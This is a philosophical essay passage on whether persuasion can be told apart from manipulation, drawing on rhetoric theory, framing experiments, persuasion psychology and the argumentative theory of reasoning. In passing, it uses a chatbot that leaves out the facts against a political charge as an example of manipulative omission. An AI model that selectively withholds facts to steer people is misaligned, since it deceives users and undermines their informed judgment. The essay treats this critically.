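Some writers accept much of what Scott said and still keep a distinction. Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca held in *The New Rhetoric* (1958) that all argument aims to win or strengthen agreement, but they distinguished *persuading*, in a narrow sense, from *convincing*. An argument that merely persuades is presented as holding only for a particular audience, while one that convinces is presented as holding for every reasonable person. Aikin (2011), in *The Rhetorical Theory of Argument is Self-Defeating*, quotes Perelman's description of this "universal audience" as everyone who is rational and competent on the matter. Speakers never meet this audience, so they have to imagine it and ask whether it would agree.

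The test gives sensible results in some cases. A campaign that makes voters dread their neighbours' contempt would not move people who have no such neighbours, so at most it persuades. A fully competent audience would treat the surgeon's "90% survive" and "10% die" as equivalent, so any extra influence of the first wording does not count as convincing.

The test then depends on who belongs to the universal audience. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca admit that each culture has its own idea of this audience, and a speaker who meets disagreement can always decide that the objectors aren't reasonable. A textbook chapter, *The Social Epistemology of Argument*, distinguishes *acceptance*, what people do agree to, from *acceptability*, what they ought to agree to. If the universal audience consists of the people a culture regards as reasonable, the test measures acceptance. If it consists of the people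 who respond correctly to good reasons, the test measures acceptability, but then we need to know what a good reason is before we can imagine the audience. I think the test is therefore useful for noticing one's own tricks, but it cannot replace a standard of good reasons.

In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), the American pragmatist philosopher Richard Rorty says that the world exists independently of human minds but descriptions of it do not, and that only descriptions can be true or false. He thinks people can tell good reasons from other influences within a settled way of talking, but that the distinction between reasons and causes begins to lose its use when a whole vocabulary changes. In his account, Europeans adopted Galileo's mechanics and the language of socialist politics by gradually getting used to new words and dropping the old ones, not by deciding on the strength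 of arguments.

This view concedes much to the sceptic, but Rorty still insists on a difference between persuasion and force. He is content to call "true" whatever emerges from free and open discussion, and he names practical conditions for such discussion, including a free press, independent courts, widespread education and enough leisure to listen to many different people. In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, a torturer makes Winston Smith believe that two and two are five. Rorty thinks we can see what is wrong here without a theory of mathematical truth, because the important thing is that Winston be able to say what he believes without getting hurt.

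Rorty's distinction is principled, since one can check whether the press is free without approving of what it prints. But it separates persuasion from force, and manipulation can happen without force even where the press is free. Rorty's conditions do rule out some manipulation, such as a sect stopping its members from talking to outsiders. They don't rule out what the surgeon does, because his patient is free to consult anyone.

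### Does the strong claim refute itself?

The oldest reply applies the strong claim to itself. If the claim is true whether or not anyone accepts it, at least one truth doesn't depend on persuasion. If it is true only for those it has persuaded, everyone else can ignore it. Antal similarly argues that Fish's account of how language shapes belief cannot establish its own validity. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas makes a related charge of "performative contradiction" against critics who argue that argument is only rhetoric, because they rely on the authority of argument while rejecting it.

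Christopher Tindale, who defends a rhetorical theory of argument, answers that it may be consistent to use argument to show that argument lacks the value people attribute to it. This seems partly right. One can show that a ruler is inaccurate by measuring the same table with it twice and getting different results. But those measurements don't give the table's true length, and the strong claim is supposed to be a positive account of truth.

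Aikin criticizes the theory that arguments exist to win agreement and are good only insofar as they win it from the audience addressed. He tries to show that the theory fails even for someone who already accepts it. His first argument, which he calls "quick and dirty", is that he has read the case for the theory and it didn't convince him, so it is a bad case by the theory's own standard. Anonymous reviewers replied, in effect, that he was not part of the theorists' audience. But one of the theorists, James Crosswhite, says he is writing for philosophers and teachers of writing and critical thinking, a group that includes Aikin.

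Aikin's more serious argument starts from the difference between being convinced by something and taking it to be true. He says he found himself convinced by almost everything Bill Clinton said, but would hardly call it true. Someone who accepts the rhetorical theory must hold that the only function of the arguments that persuaded her was to persuade her. Aikin thinks that once she sees this, she can no longer believe the theory wholeheartedly and can only report that it has had an effect on her.

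Macintosh and Wein (2009), in *Commentary on Aikin*, responded to an earlier version. They say the quick argument doesn't show that the theory defeats itself, since a theory that fails to convince someone has simply failed. They also doubt that anyone can be convinced of something without thinking it true, because "I think the moon is made of green cheese, but it isn't true" is a contradiction. And they ask why an argument that aims at agreement couldn't also supply good reasons. The last point is fair, since a lawyer who wants the jury to agree with her may do best by producing the murder weapon.

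The rhetorical theory's mistake is to make agreement the *only* measure of an argument's quality, not to say that arguments aim at agreement. Aikin has a simpler objection to this. People sometimes say, "I was convinced, but it was a bad argument." He calls this argumentative regret, and victims of manipulation typically feel it. The theory can explain this regret by saying that a later speaker has changed their minds. But suppose a woman leaves a cult after her brother shows her that its leader invented his miracles, and then a recruiter talks her back in. Each time she changes her mind, she says that she had been fooled before. If agreement is the only measure, her brother's argument and the recruiter's were equally good, because both persuaded her. That seems a stronger reason to reject the theory than any contradiction in stating it.

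Aikin's objection does not rule out modest versions of the theory. He thinks success with an audience is probably one way among others to assess an argument. Defenders of the strong version sometimes say that theirs shows more respect because it requires a speaker to start from what her listeners already believe, but confidence tricksters also start from their listeners' beliefs.

Fish has a different way out. He doesn't claim to stand outside all contexts, so he need not claim that his view is true from nowhere. Fish, in *Doing What Comes Naturally*, the collection that includes "Rhetoric", argues that our judgments always depend on the context in which we make them and are still authoritative. This protects him from the charge of self-refutation, but it also takes away most of his support for the sceptic. If context-bound judgments are authoritative, so is the judgment that a certain advertisement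 is manipulative. Fish may even agree, since he often says that giving up belief in ultimate foundations leaves everyday practice as it was. (This may be one reason why Danisch (2012), in *Stanley Fish is not a Sophist*, denies that he belongs with the sophists, who had practical skills to teach.)

### Realism and Habermas

Richard Cherwitz and James Hikins accept that rhetoric contributes to knowledge but deny that it creates what people know. In their theory, "rhetorical perspectivism", everyone sees the same world, each from one position in it. Five witnesses to a car crash may give five different accounts of the same crash. By comparing accounts, they can learn more about it than any one of them saw. Cherwitz argues that the whole exchange produces knowledge, even if no single speech does.

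The example shows that disagreement is compatible with a single reality, although it doesn't prove that there is one. It also plausibly explains what is wrong with one-sided persuasion. A speaker who describes only what can be seen from one corner of the street, and steers people away from the other witnesses, keeps them from something they could have learned. Bengtson (2024), in *The Epistemology of Rhetoric*, agrees that his field needs more than the constructivists have given it. Writing about politics after Trump's election and the Brexit vote, he says that postmodern theories of rhetoric are good at questioning claims to truth but can't support one claim against a competing one. He doesn't want to return to absolute truths either, so he is looking for a position between Scott's and the realists'.

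Habermas draws the line without relying on realism. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he distinguishes *communicative* action, in which speakers try to reach an understanding, from *strategic* action, in which they try to get a result. Strategic action can be open, as in haggling or threatening, or concealed, as when a speaker only pretends to seek an understanding. Habermas classes manipulation as concealed strategic action. In earlier work, he explained truth as what people would agree on in an ideal discussion. One can therefore connect truth closely to argument and still distinguish honest argument from manipulation.

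Habermas's distinction suggests a practical test of whether the speaker's approach would still work if she told the listener what she was doing. If the surgeon said, "I'm telling you how many survive because that makes people more likely to agree", her patient would probably ask how many die. If the chatbot said that it had left out the facts against the charge, the voter would look for them. Both speakers fail the test, which applies whatever we think of the operation or the charge.

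The test also counts some harmless influence as manipulation. A husband who says, "I'm only complimenting you to cheer you up", has probably ruined the compliment, and a teacher who pretends not to know the answer so that her pupils will work it out can't tell them she is pretending. Fish raises a different objection, that nobody can enter a discussion without interests and assumptions. That is a problem for Habermas's ideal discussion, but less of one for the test, which requires only that a speaker could admit to her interests.

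### Can a constructivist object to lying?

Someone who thinks that people construct truth can still recognise lies, although lying looks like the hardest case for that view because a lie seems to need a truth to depart from. A lie is a mismatch between what a speaker says and what he believes, so recognising one doesn't require a theory of how beliefs match the world. Suppose a man tells his friend there is no beer left, believing that there is, but his flatmate has just drunk the last bottle. The man is lying even though what he says is true, because he believes it is false.

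Scott therefore has a good objection to lying. People who can't be certain of anything depend on one another's honest reports, and a liar spoils their cooperative inquiry. Aikin adds that everyone judges lies by something other than whether they succeed, since success is no evidence that a lie was just.

The strong claim causes trouble only if it extends to the speaker's own beliefs. If persuasion settles those too, a liar who convinces everyone that he is sincere is sincere, and so hasn't lied. A constructivist who wants to condemn lying therefore has to accept that what a speaker believes doesn't depend on what he can persuade others he believes.

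Once the constructivist accepts that much, she can object to more than lies. The surgeon and the chatbot say nothing false, but she can still ask whether a speaker withheld something they expected the listener to care about. That question is again about what the speaker knew or thought, and it is close to Breakey's test for rational manipulation. But she has no argument that would oblige everyone to be honest. If she met people who admired successful trickery, as the Greeks often admired Odysseus, she could only try to change their minds. The realist isn't much better off, because proving to Odysseus that his story is false gives him no reason to stop telling it.

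## The view that all persuasion works partly by non-rational means

Someone can accept that there are facts no amount of talk will change, and still doubt that facts alone ever persuade anybody. A speaker has a voice, a face and a reputation, and she has to put her facts into some words and in some order. None of these is a reason for her conclusion, but any of them may help to win people over. The ubiquity objection starts from this observation and runs as follows:

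1. If a principled line separates persuasion from manipulation, it is that persuasion works only by giving reasons, while manipulation works at least partly by non-rational influence.
2. All persuasion works at least partly by non-rational influence.
3. So, by this line, all persuasion is manipulation.
4. A line with everything on one side of it separates nothing, so there is no principled line.

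The first premise is about definitions and the second is about psychology. The second is trivially true if it means only that every message has features that aren't reasons, since those features might play no part in persuading anyone. The objection works only if they always help change people's minds. Psychologists test whether such features have an effect by keeping the facts the same and varying something else.

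### Ninety survive, ten die

The surgeon who tells her patient that 90% survive is relying on a well-known result. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil and colleagues asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read how many people live after each treatment, and others read how many die. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the treatment, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. Of 100 who have radiation, all survive the treatment, 77 are alive after a year and 22 after five years. Whether the figures are given as survival or deaths, surgery is riskier at first but better in the long run.

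The psychologist Amos Tversky was one of McNeil's co-authors. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) report that 18% of those who read the survival figures chose radiation, against 44% of those who read the mortality figures. They argue that cutting the immediate risk of death from 10% to zero feels like a bigger improvement than raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%. The effect was no smaller for experienced physicians than for patients. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) describes a later study in which doctors were again just as prone to such effects. Medical training did not protect these physicians from framing, although Gorgias thought that speech would lose much of its power over people who knew the facts.

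*Describing treatment effects to patients*, a review of 40 framing experiments by other researchers, found the same pattern. People were about one and a half times as likely to prefer surgery when they read survival figures.

Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, doubt that the choice between "live" and "die" swayed McNeil's participants. The mortality version stated that 10 patients die during or soon after surgery, 32 by the end of the first year and 66 by the end of five years. The 66 deaths include the earlier ones, but a reader who takes each figure as new will count 108 deaths among 100 patients. Macchi and Zulato first repeated the experiment with 150 Italian students. About 81% chose surgery on the survival figures and 20% on the mortality figures, and students of medicine and statistics showed the same effect as the others. Several students remarked that the figures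 added up to more than 100.

The researchers then rewrote the mortality figures so that adding them gave the correct total: 10 die during treatment, 22 more within a year and 34 more within five years. In an experiment with 180 students, the old wording again produced a large gap, with surgery chosen by 64% of those shown the survival figures and 22% of those shown the mortality figures. With the new wording, the shares were 73% and 71%.

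If Macchi and Zulato are right, many people in the most famous experiment on medical framing reasoned sensibly from numbers they had misread. That is still bad for informed consent, but a doctor can notice the mistake and correct it. Their explanation doesn't cover every case, though. An earlier, smaller study found a framing effect with separate figures for each period, and errors in addition can't explain an effect when the surgeon gives only one figure.

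Her patient may instead be taking the wording as a hint. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full before, so a choice between two accurate descriptions can carry information. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie call this "information leakage" in their 2006 paper "Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames". A surgeon who talks about survival may seem to recommend the operation, and a patient who trusts her has some reason to follow a recommendation.

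It is also unclear how much wording matters in real clinics. In *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, Siminoff and Fetting studied how 100 patients and physicians decided on further treatment for breast cancer, and found no significant link between framing and choice. But the physicians tended to frame outcomes in similar ways, so the study had little variation in framing to compare.

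### Central and peripheral routes

The best-known theory of when such influences matter is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. People who are willing and able to do this take the *central* route: they weigh the arguments and agree or disagree based on their own thoughts about them. People who don't care or are distracted take the *peripheral* route and go by simple cues such as the speaker's expertise or good looks. Much persuasion falls between these two ends of the scale.

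Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this by giving undergraduates a case for something they opposed. They varied the strength of the arguments, the expertise of the source and how much the issue mattered to the students personally. Macmillan's textbook graph of the results, *Effect of persuasive arguments on attitude under various experimental conditions*, shows that the strength of the arguments had more effect than the source's expertise when the issue mattered to the students, and less when it didn't.

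Chaiken (1980) obtained an even cleaner result with likable and unlikable speakers. Participants with a stake in the issue changed their opinions more if they read six arguments than if they read fewer, and the speaker's likability made no difference to them. For participants with little at stake, likability made a difference and the number of arguments did not. This counts against the second premise, because it is a case in which an obvious non-rational influence was present and had no detectable effect on the people who were paying attention. (It may have had an effect too small for the experiment to pick up.)

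The model also helps the sceptic because the same feature can persuade by either route. Petty and Briñol (2008), in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, give the example of an attractive person endorsing a beauty product. Someone flicking through a magazine just forms a pleasant association with the product, while someone thinking hard about it treats the endorser's looks as evidence that it works. Similarly, adding weak arguments makes a message more persuasive to inattentive readers, who simply count the arguments, but less persuasive to careful readers, who notice that the extra ones are weak.

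A source can influence even people who examine its message closely. When the message is ambiguous, an expert's name can bias their thoughts about it. In another experiment, participants read about a new painkiller called Confrin and learned only afterwards whether the information came from a federal agency or from a class report by a 14-year-old. Naming the agency made them more favourable to the drug if the message was strong but less favourable if it was weak, apparently because it gave them confidence in the objections they had already thought of. The source influenced these readers by strengthening their own response to the arguments, which is not what people usually mean when they complain of being manipulated.

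These experiments are weaker evidence for the power of good reasons than they seem. Researchers in this tradition usually choose their "strong" arguments by testing several on similar people and keeping the ones that prompt favourable thoughts. The results therefore show that attentive people respond to arguments that people like them find convincing, whether or not those arguments are sound.

### Kruglanski's single route

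Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, deny that there are two routes. Their "unimodel" treats arguments and cues as evidence that people use in the same way. Suppose Dr Smith, a noted environmental specialist, argues for banning freon from household appliances because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener already believes anything that thins the ozone layer should be banned, so the argument convinces him. Another has no view about ozone but believes experts are right, so Dr Smith's expertise convinces him. Both combine a general belief with a particular fact and draw a conclusion. Kruglanski and Thompson compare the difference between the two listeners to that between a tablet and a caplet of the same painkiller.

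Kruglanski and Thompson argue that so many experiments seem to show two routes partly because some information is harder to take in. If a speaker's credentials take up one line and her arguments a page, a distracted reader will absorb only the credentials. But an experimenter could instead describe the credentials at length and state the argument in a sentence. They also point out that some experiments varied two things at once. In a 1985 study, Petty and his colleagues gave students either good arguments from a prestigious source or poor arguments from an unimpressive one. Among students whom the issue affected, the difference in attitudes was still there 10 to 14 days later. The experimenters attributed this to careful thought about the arguments, but the students could equally have been thinking about the source.

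If Kruglanski and Thompson's unimodel is right, much of the influence classed as non-rational in the second premise is rational. The unimodel removes the psychological difference between making an argument and displaying a doctorate, which at first seems to support the ubiquity objection. But it does this by treating the doctorate as evidence, and evidence is a reason for belief. An expert's word is a good reason to believe her about her own subject.

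Even if all persuasion works through one psychological process, it doesn't follow that every influence is equally rational, because by "evidence" they mean whatever the listener considers relevant. A man who believes that handsome people are honest will treat a salesman's good looks as evidence, and his reasoning will have the same form as that of the listener who trusts Dr Smith. To find fault with him, one has to ask whether handsome people really are more honest, which is a separate question from how persuasion works.

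The philosopher Neil Levy makes a similar case for nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, meant to steer people without removing any option. An employer might enrol new staff in the pension scheme unless they opt out. Levy thinks this is an implicit recommendation, and that staff who have no reason to distrust the employer respond rationally when they stay in. McKenna accepts this for pensions but not for every nudge. Some public urinals have a picture of a fly in the bowl to improve men's aim. If the picture works, it does so without conveying a recommendation or any reason why splashing is bad.

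### Effects that have shrunk

The strength of these influences is uncertain, and the evidence for several of the most striking findings has weakened in the last fifteen years. In a 2022 paper, "The Effectiveness of Nudging", Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined the results of many studies of nudges. Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied in the same journal later that year that they found no evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias, which makes the published average too high because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Some nudges may still work, since an average across defaults, reminders and cafeteria displays can hide a few strong effects among many weak ones. But nobody can cite a large average effect as proof that minor changes in presentation strongly influence people in every setting.

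Social priming has replicated less well. This is the idea that incidental cues, such as a few words about old age, can change people's behaviour without their noticing. Reliable effects of this kind would strongly support the ubiquity objection, because such cues are everywhere and nobody could guard against them. But when groups of laboratories jointly repeated well-known social psychology experiments, several effects failed to appear, and priming became a particular embarrassment for the field.

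Ego depletion is the idea that self-control runs down with use, so that a tired person gives in more easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the philosopher Michael Cholbi's proposal that manipulators may exploit it by wearing down a target's resistance to temptation. A large test across many laboratories in 2021, in which supporters of the theory took part, found no effect. The blog Replication Index reports that defenders have blamed differences between the laboratories, and replies that an effect is fragile by definition if such small differences can abolish it. Nagging may still work without ego depletion, because people often give in to make it stop.

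The evidence that careful thinking plays a part in persuasion has also weakened. A 1983 experiment found that the quality of an argument matters more to people who enjoy thinking. When a group of laboratories repeated it with 2,365 participants, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones, but the figures in FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* imply that quality explained only about 3% of the variation in people's judgments. The laboratories found no reliable sign that quality mattered more to people who enjoy thinking. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, repeated the experiment at nine sites with an improved procedure and 1,219 participants. They did find that quality mattered more to people who enjoy thinking, but the difference was much smaller than in the study that had introduced the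 improved procedure.

More recent work also casts doubt on the idea that people judge arguments impartially. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih 2025) reports three experiments in which people's existing beliefs about a political topic affected their evaluation of arguments more than the arguments' quality did. This is weaker evidence of irrationality than it may seem, because prior beliefs can be good reasons. Anyone who knows that the earth is round should suspect a clever argument that it is flat, even before finding the flaw.

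So the second premise is true of a great deal of persuasion, but no one has shown that it is true of all persuasion. The experiments compare group averages, and an average can shift by twenty percentage points even if many individuals don't shift at all. In Tversky and Kahneman's study, more than half of the people who read about deaths still chose surgery.

A sceptic might find a better argument in family relationships than in laboratory studies, since correcting for publication bias wouldn't weaken it. McKenna discusses an example from the philosopher George Tsai, in which a father, Peter, bombards his daughter Claire with arguments for going to law school instead of studying philosophy. The arguments may be good, but Claire can't easily consider them apart from the fact that her father is pressing them on her, and Tsai thinks that this distorts her deliberation. If he is right, giving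 reasons is itself a source of pressure that isn't a reason, at least between people who matter to each other.

### Does it follow that there is no line?

Even if the second premise is true and every persuader benefits from something other than her reasons, the conclusion still depends on the first premise, that non-rational influence is what makes an act manipulative. The job applicant's good suit is one reason to reject that premise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two more. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to people are not obviously manipulative, even if they tell smokers nothing new. Similarly, someone who invokes the Golden Rule by asking a bully to imagine being bullied appeals at least as much to his feelings as to any fact, but few people would accuse her of manipulating him.

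The ubiquity objection is therefore a good argument against defining manipulation as any influence that isn't purely rational. It doesn't refute definitions based on other features, such as planting false suspicions, as Iago does, or making refusal painful, as a blackmailer does. Nobody has shown that all persuaders do either of these things. To conclude from the ubiquity of non-rational influence that there is no line, the sceptic would also have to show that all persuasion has every other feature proposed as the mark of manipulation.

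The objection also fails to distinguish whether an influence is present from how much depends on it. For example, in another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 150 people made two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the 150, 73% chose both the sure gain and the gamble on the loss. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When the experimenters added up the options for people, everybody chose the better pair.

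The effect came entirely from how the experimenters had split up the problem, and it disappeared as soon as people saw the whole problem. Reasons don't lose their influence in this way. If a patient wants the operation because it gives him a better chance of being alive in five years, showing him the same figures in another form will not put him off. One can therefore ask how much of the agreement a persuader wins would survive a fuller and plainer presentation of the same facts. Among Macchi and Zulato's students, the gap between the two versions fell from 42 percentage points to 2 when the figures were easier to add. In the study I.M. Matters describes, people made the most accurate decisions when they had survival rates, death rates and the relative reduction in deaths together.

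The surgeon can apply this test by giving her patient both figures and seeing whether he still agrees. If he does, her original wording made little difference to his decision.

If all persuasion works partly by non-rational means, the difference between persuasion and manipulation looks like a matter of degree, like the difference between being sober and being drunk. Sceptics who want to show that the line isn't sharp may welcome this. But a line based on how much an influence depends on wording would still be principled, even though somebody has to decide where to set it. The measure would give the same result whichever side of a campaign used the influence, just as a breathalyser gives the same reading whoever is driving.

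The test works best where two messages contain the same information, as the survival and mortality figures do, but most persuasion doesn't involve such pairs. It is much harder to say what a fuller and plainer presentation of a funeral speech or a photograph of a famine would be.

### Feelings that respond to facts

McKenna gives several reasons to doubt the common assumption that a plain presentation must be unemotional. He borrows the term "objective style" from the philosopher Vid Simoniti for persuasion that sets out facts and arguments openly and keeps the speaker's personality out of it. An academic paper is the usual example. Satire, personal testimony and most films depart from this style, so they can seem to persuade by non-rational means.

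McKenna's main counterexample is the film about factory farming. A narrator could list what happens to the animals and conclude that it is wrong, but McKenna thinks this would distract viewers from the images. A viewer who feels horror is taking in how bad the facts are. She might have read the statistics for years without grasping that.

Emotion can therefore be rational in the same way as belief, by responding to how things are. If the viewer learned that the film-makers had staged the scenes, her horror at the industry ought to fade, just as a belief ought to when the evidence for it turns out to be forged. A rousing soundtrack, by contrast, would stir her equally over footage of a well-run farm, and to that extent it is a non-rational influence even if she is right to be horrified.

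As with guilt and pity, we still have to judge whether the horror is deserved, but part of that question is factual. Suppose the film-makers visited fifty farms and used footage from only the worst one. The viewer's horror then fits what she saw but not the industry she now condemns, and we could show this by visiting the other forty-nine.

McKenna also argues that an appeal that gives no reasons for a belief can still lead to a rational change of mind. His example comes from Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies how people's values affect their views on science. Kahan suggests presenting climate change to conservatives as an opportunity for business and new technology. This gives a conservative no reason to think that the climate is changing. But if her politics had been stopping her from considering the evidence, she may now consider it and be convinced. McKenna thinks that her change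 of mind is rational because it rests on the evidence in the end.

This seems right about some conservatives and not about others. One may look at the temperature records. Another may just feel that climate change is now something people like her believe in, and she would have accepted a false claim as readily if it had been presented the same way. The speaker did the same thing to both. McKenna can agree, because he insists that one can't tell from the content of a message why somebody accepted it. Even a page of sound arguments may persuade someone only because the conclusion suits her politics.

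The objective style can even make manipulation easier. McKenna also describes a philosopher who summarises the arguments for and against her favourite theory but slants the summary heavily towards her own side. Her sober manner helps her mislead readers, because those who think she is impartial will not look for what she left out. Someone checking for loaded words or emotional music would object to the bloody, noisy farm film but not to her summary, even though the film might leave its audience better informed.

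## The view that reasoning evolved for persuasion

A sceptic can accept that people sometimes respond only to arguments and still ask what arguments are for. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could produce arguments to convince others and evaluate the arguments others gave them. On the traditional view, people reason to find the truth and make good decisions, and the usefulness of reasoning for persuasion is a side effect. Mercier and Sperber's book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) adds that people also use reasons to justify themselves. If their "argumentative theory" is right, giving reasons may be just one more way of influencing an audience.

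### What arguments do for speakers and listeners

Mercier and Sperber use the "function" of a trait to mean the effect that explains why it evolved and persisted. Human feet, for example, are better suited to walking than to running, which is good evidence that walking is their main function. Mercier and Sperber look for similar evidence in the strengths and weaknesses of reasoning.

Proponents of this view start from the observation that people learn most of what they know from others, whose interests often differ from their own. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people therefore have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation. The two most important mechanisms adjust trust to a speaker's competence and goodwill, and check what she says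 against what the listener already believes.

These checks also block true information. Suppose a man picks mushrooms that he thinks are a safe kind, and a stranger tells him they are poisonous. If she is a botanist, she can tell him so. If she has no credentials, she can start from something he already accepts, such as that the safe kind has brown gills, and point out that these gills are white. He would then have to contradict himself to reject her conclusion, so he can accept her argument without trusting her much.

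If reasoning evolved for persuasion, people who want to convince others should look mainly for points on their own side. They needn't look very hard, because a listener who disagrees will object and they can then improve their case. Listeners should judge arguments more strictly, at least when they don't already accept the conclusion. Reasoning should work best in discussions between people who disagree.

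### Four cards, alone and in groups

The best-known evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. Which ones must you turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? Most people choose E and 4. The correct answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. Only about 10% of people get this right on their own, and paying them to do well makes little difference.

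In 1998, the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the puzzle to students working alone and to twenty groups of five or six. Nine percent of the students working alone solved it, compared with 70% of the groups that began by discussing it and 80% of the groups whose members first tried it by themselves. At the individual success rate, fewer than half of the groups should have contained anyone who could solve the puzzle alone, so some groups must have worked out an answer that none of their members had at the start.

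Mercier and Sperber cite transcripts in which most people changed their minds only once they were thoroughly convinced that their first answer was wrong, as evidence that they weren't just deferring to whoever seemed cleverest. It would also have been hard to identify the right person to follow, since general intelligence is only moderately correlated with success on the task (0.33).

Later studies found smaller gains. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, cite one in which success rose from 9% alone to 50% in groups, and another in which it rose from 20% to 63%. The largest collection of such discussions is Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos's *DeliData* (2021), which recorded 500 groups of two to five people discussing the puzzle by online chat. About 11% of participants gave the right answer beforehand and 33% afterwards. In 44% of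 the groups that ended with a correct answer, nobody had started with one. The groups were smaller than Moshman and Geil's, and typing to strangers may work less well than talking. Even so, the rise from 10% to 80% that Mercier and Sperber reported in 2011 now looks like the top of the range.

Discussion can also make people worse at reasoning. Massolo and colleagues asked 239 Argentinian students, alone or in groups, whether the conclusions of eight short arguments followed from their premises. Groups did better on valid arguments, with 81% correct against 68% for individuals. But they did worse on the two invalid arguments with believable conclusions, averaging 0.99 correct answers against 1.22 for individuals. In one of these, the premises were that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses, and the conclusion was that some writers are not famous women. This doesn't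 follow, because the premises allow that every writer is a famous woman.

The argumentative theory can explain this. When everyone in a group already agrees with a conclusion, nobody has a motive to look for the flaw, and each member gives the others more reasons to believe it. But the students in these groups did not answer alone first, so we can't tell which groups began in agreement.

### Rejecting one's own arguments

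If people reason mainly to convince others, they should be less critical of their own arguments than of other people's. This is difficult to test, because other people's arguments may be worse. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, avoided this problem by tricking people into judging their own arguments as if they were someone else's.

The researchers gave 237 Americans five logic problems and asked them to choose an answer to each and explain their choice. Participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and explanation from "another participant", and could change their minds. On one problem, the reminder showed an answer the participant hadn't given, and the participant's real answer and explanation were presented as the other person's.

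When the researchers described the trick afterwards, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. Of the others, 56% had rejected the explanation they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of their explanations for wrong answers and 41% of those for right answers, so the share of these participants with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%.

In a second experiment, 174 people gave a quick, intuitive answer and then explained it. Having to explain did not improve their answers. Most people kept their first answer, and they were about as likely to keep a wrong one as a right one. They later saw their own explanations presented as someone else's. Those who did not notice rejected 69% of their explanations for wrong answers and 43% of those for right answers.

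Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* cautions that the people who noticed the trick, whom the main analysis left out, tended to be the better reasoners, so the others may not have been paying much attention. Some may also have stuck with the false answer out of loyalty because they thought it was their own. Neither explanation easily accounts for why these participants rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. But they still rejected about two in five of their own good arguments, so being strict with other people's arguments does not necessarily mean judging them accurately.

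### Doubts about the evolutionary story

Experiments on living people cannot show directly why reasoning evolved. Mercier and Sperber admit that there can hardly be any archaeological evidence, and that critics may dismiss their theory as a "just so story". They answer that it makes predictions that could turn out false. This is fair, but a theory that doesn't involve evolution might make many of the same predictions. For example, people may be better at arguing than at abstract puzzles simply because they get much more practice at it.

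Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, grants that reasoning may have evolved for argument but holds that people came to use it to reflect and to weigh the consequences of decisions. Mercier and Sperber can accept much of this, since they claim only that argument is the *main* function of reasoning. They add that even people thinking alone tend to favour decisions they could justify to others. Still, a woman who works out whether she can afford a house learns something about her finances, even if she never has to defend the purchase.

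Mascarenhas (2019), in *Review of Mercier and Sperber's The Enigma of Reason*, also criticises the 2017 book for being too negative about earlier theories of reasoning. Replying to their critics, Mercier and Sperber (2019) suggest that the older theories, which treat reasoning as a tool for the solitary thinker, survive partly because people underestimate how well exchanging arguments works. They also observe, with some humour, that their theory predicts its own success, since if people are good at evaluating each other's arguments, scientists should gradually abandon the wrong theories.

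### Two lessons about persuasion

Gorgias put philosophers in the same class as enchanters, and the argumentative theory might seem to explain why he was right. Sperber and colleagues say that a speaker who only wants to produce an effect should say whatever is most likely to produce it, whether or not it is true. If natural selection favoured arguments because they influenced listeners, then someone who gives reasons and someone who flatters are doing the same kind of thing by different means. On this reading, calling one a persuader and the other a manipulator only shows which means we respect more.

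But this describes only the speaker's side. In Mercier and Sperber's theory, arguments are worth making only because listeners check them, and listeners check them because some are bad. A traveller may show her passport at the border only to get into the country, but that is still different from climbing over the fence. Similarly, a speaker's motive for giving an argument doesn't settle whether she has submitted it to the listener's judgment or bypassed that judgment.

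This second reading assumes that listeners' checks accomplish something. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian doubts that they do. In laboratory tests, people distinguish lies from truths correctly only about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Michaelian concludes that communication is reliable mostly because speakers tend to be honest. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, replies that speakers are honest largely because listeners are vigilant. A lie can be discovered weeks later, and people then stop trusting the liar. Most laboratory tests leave this out, because the participants judge strangers they will never meet again.

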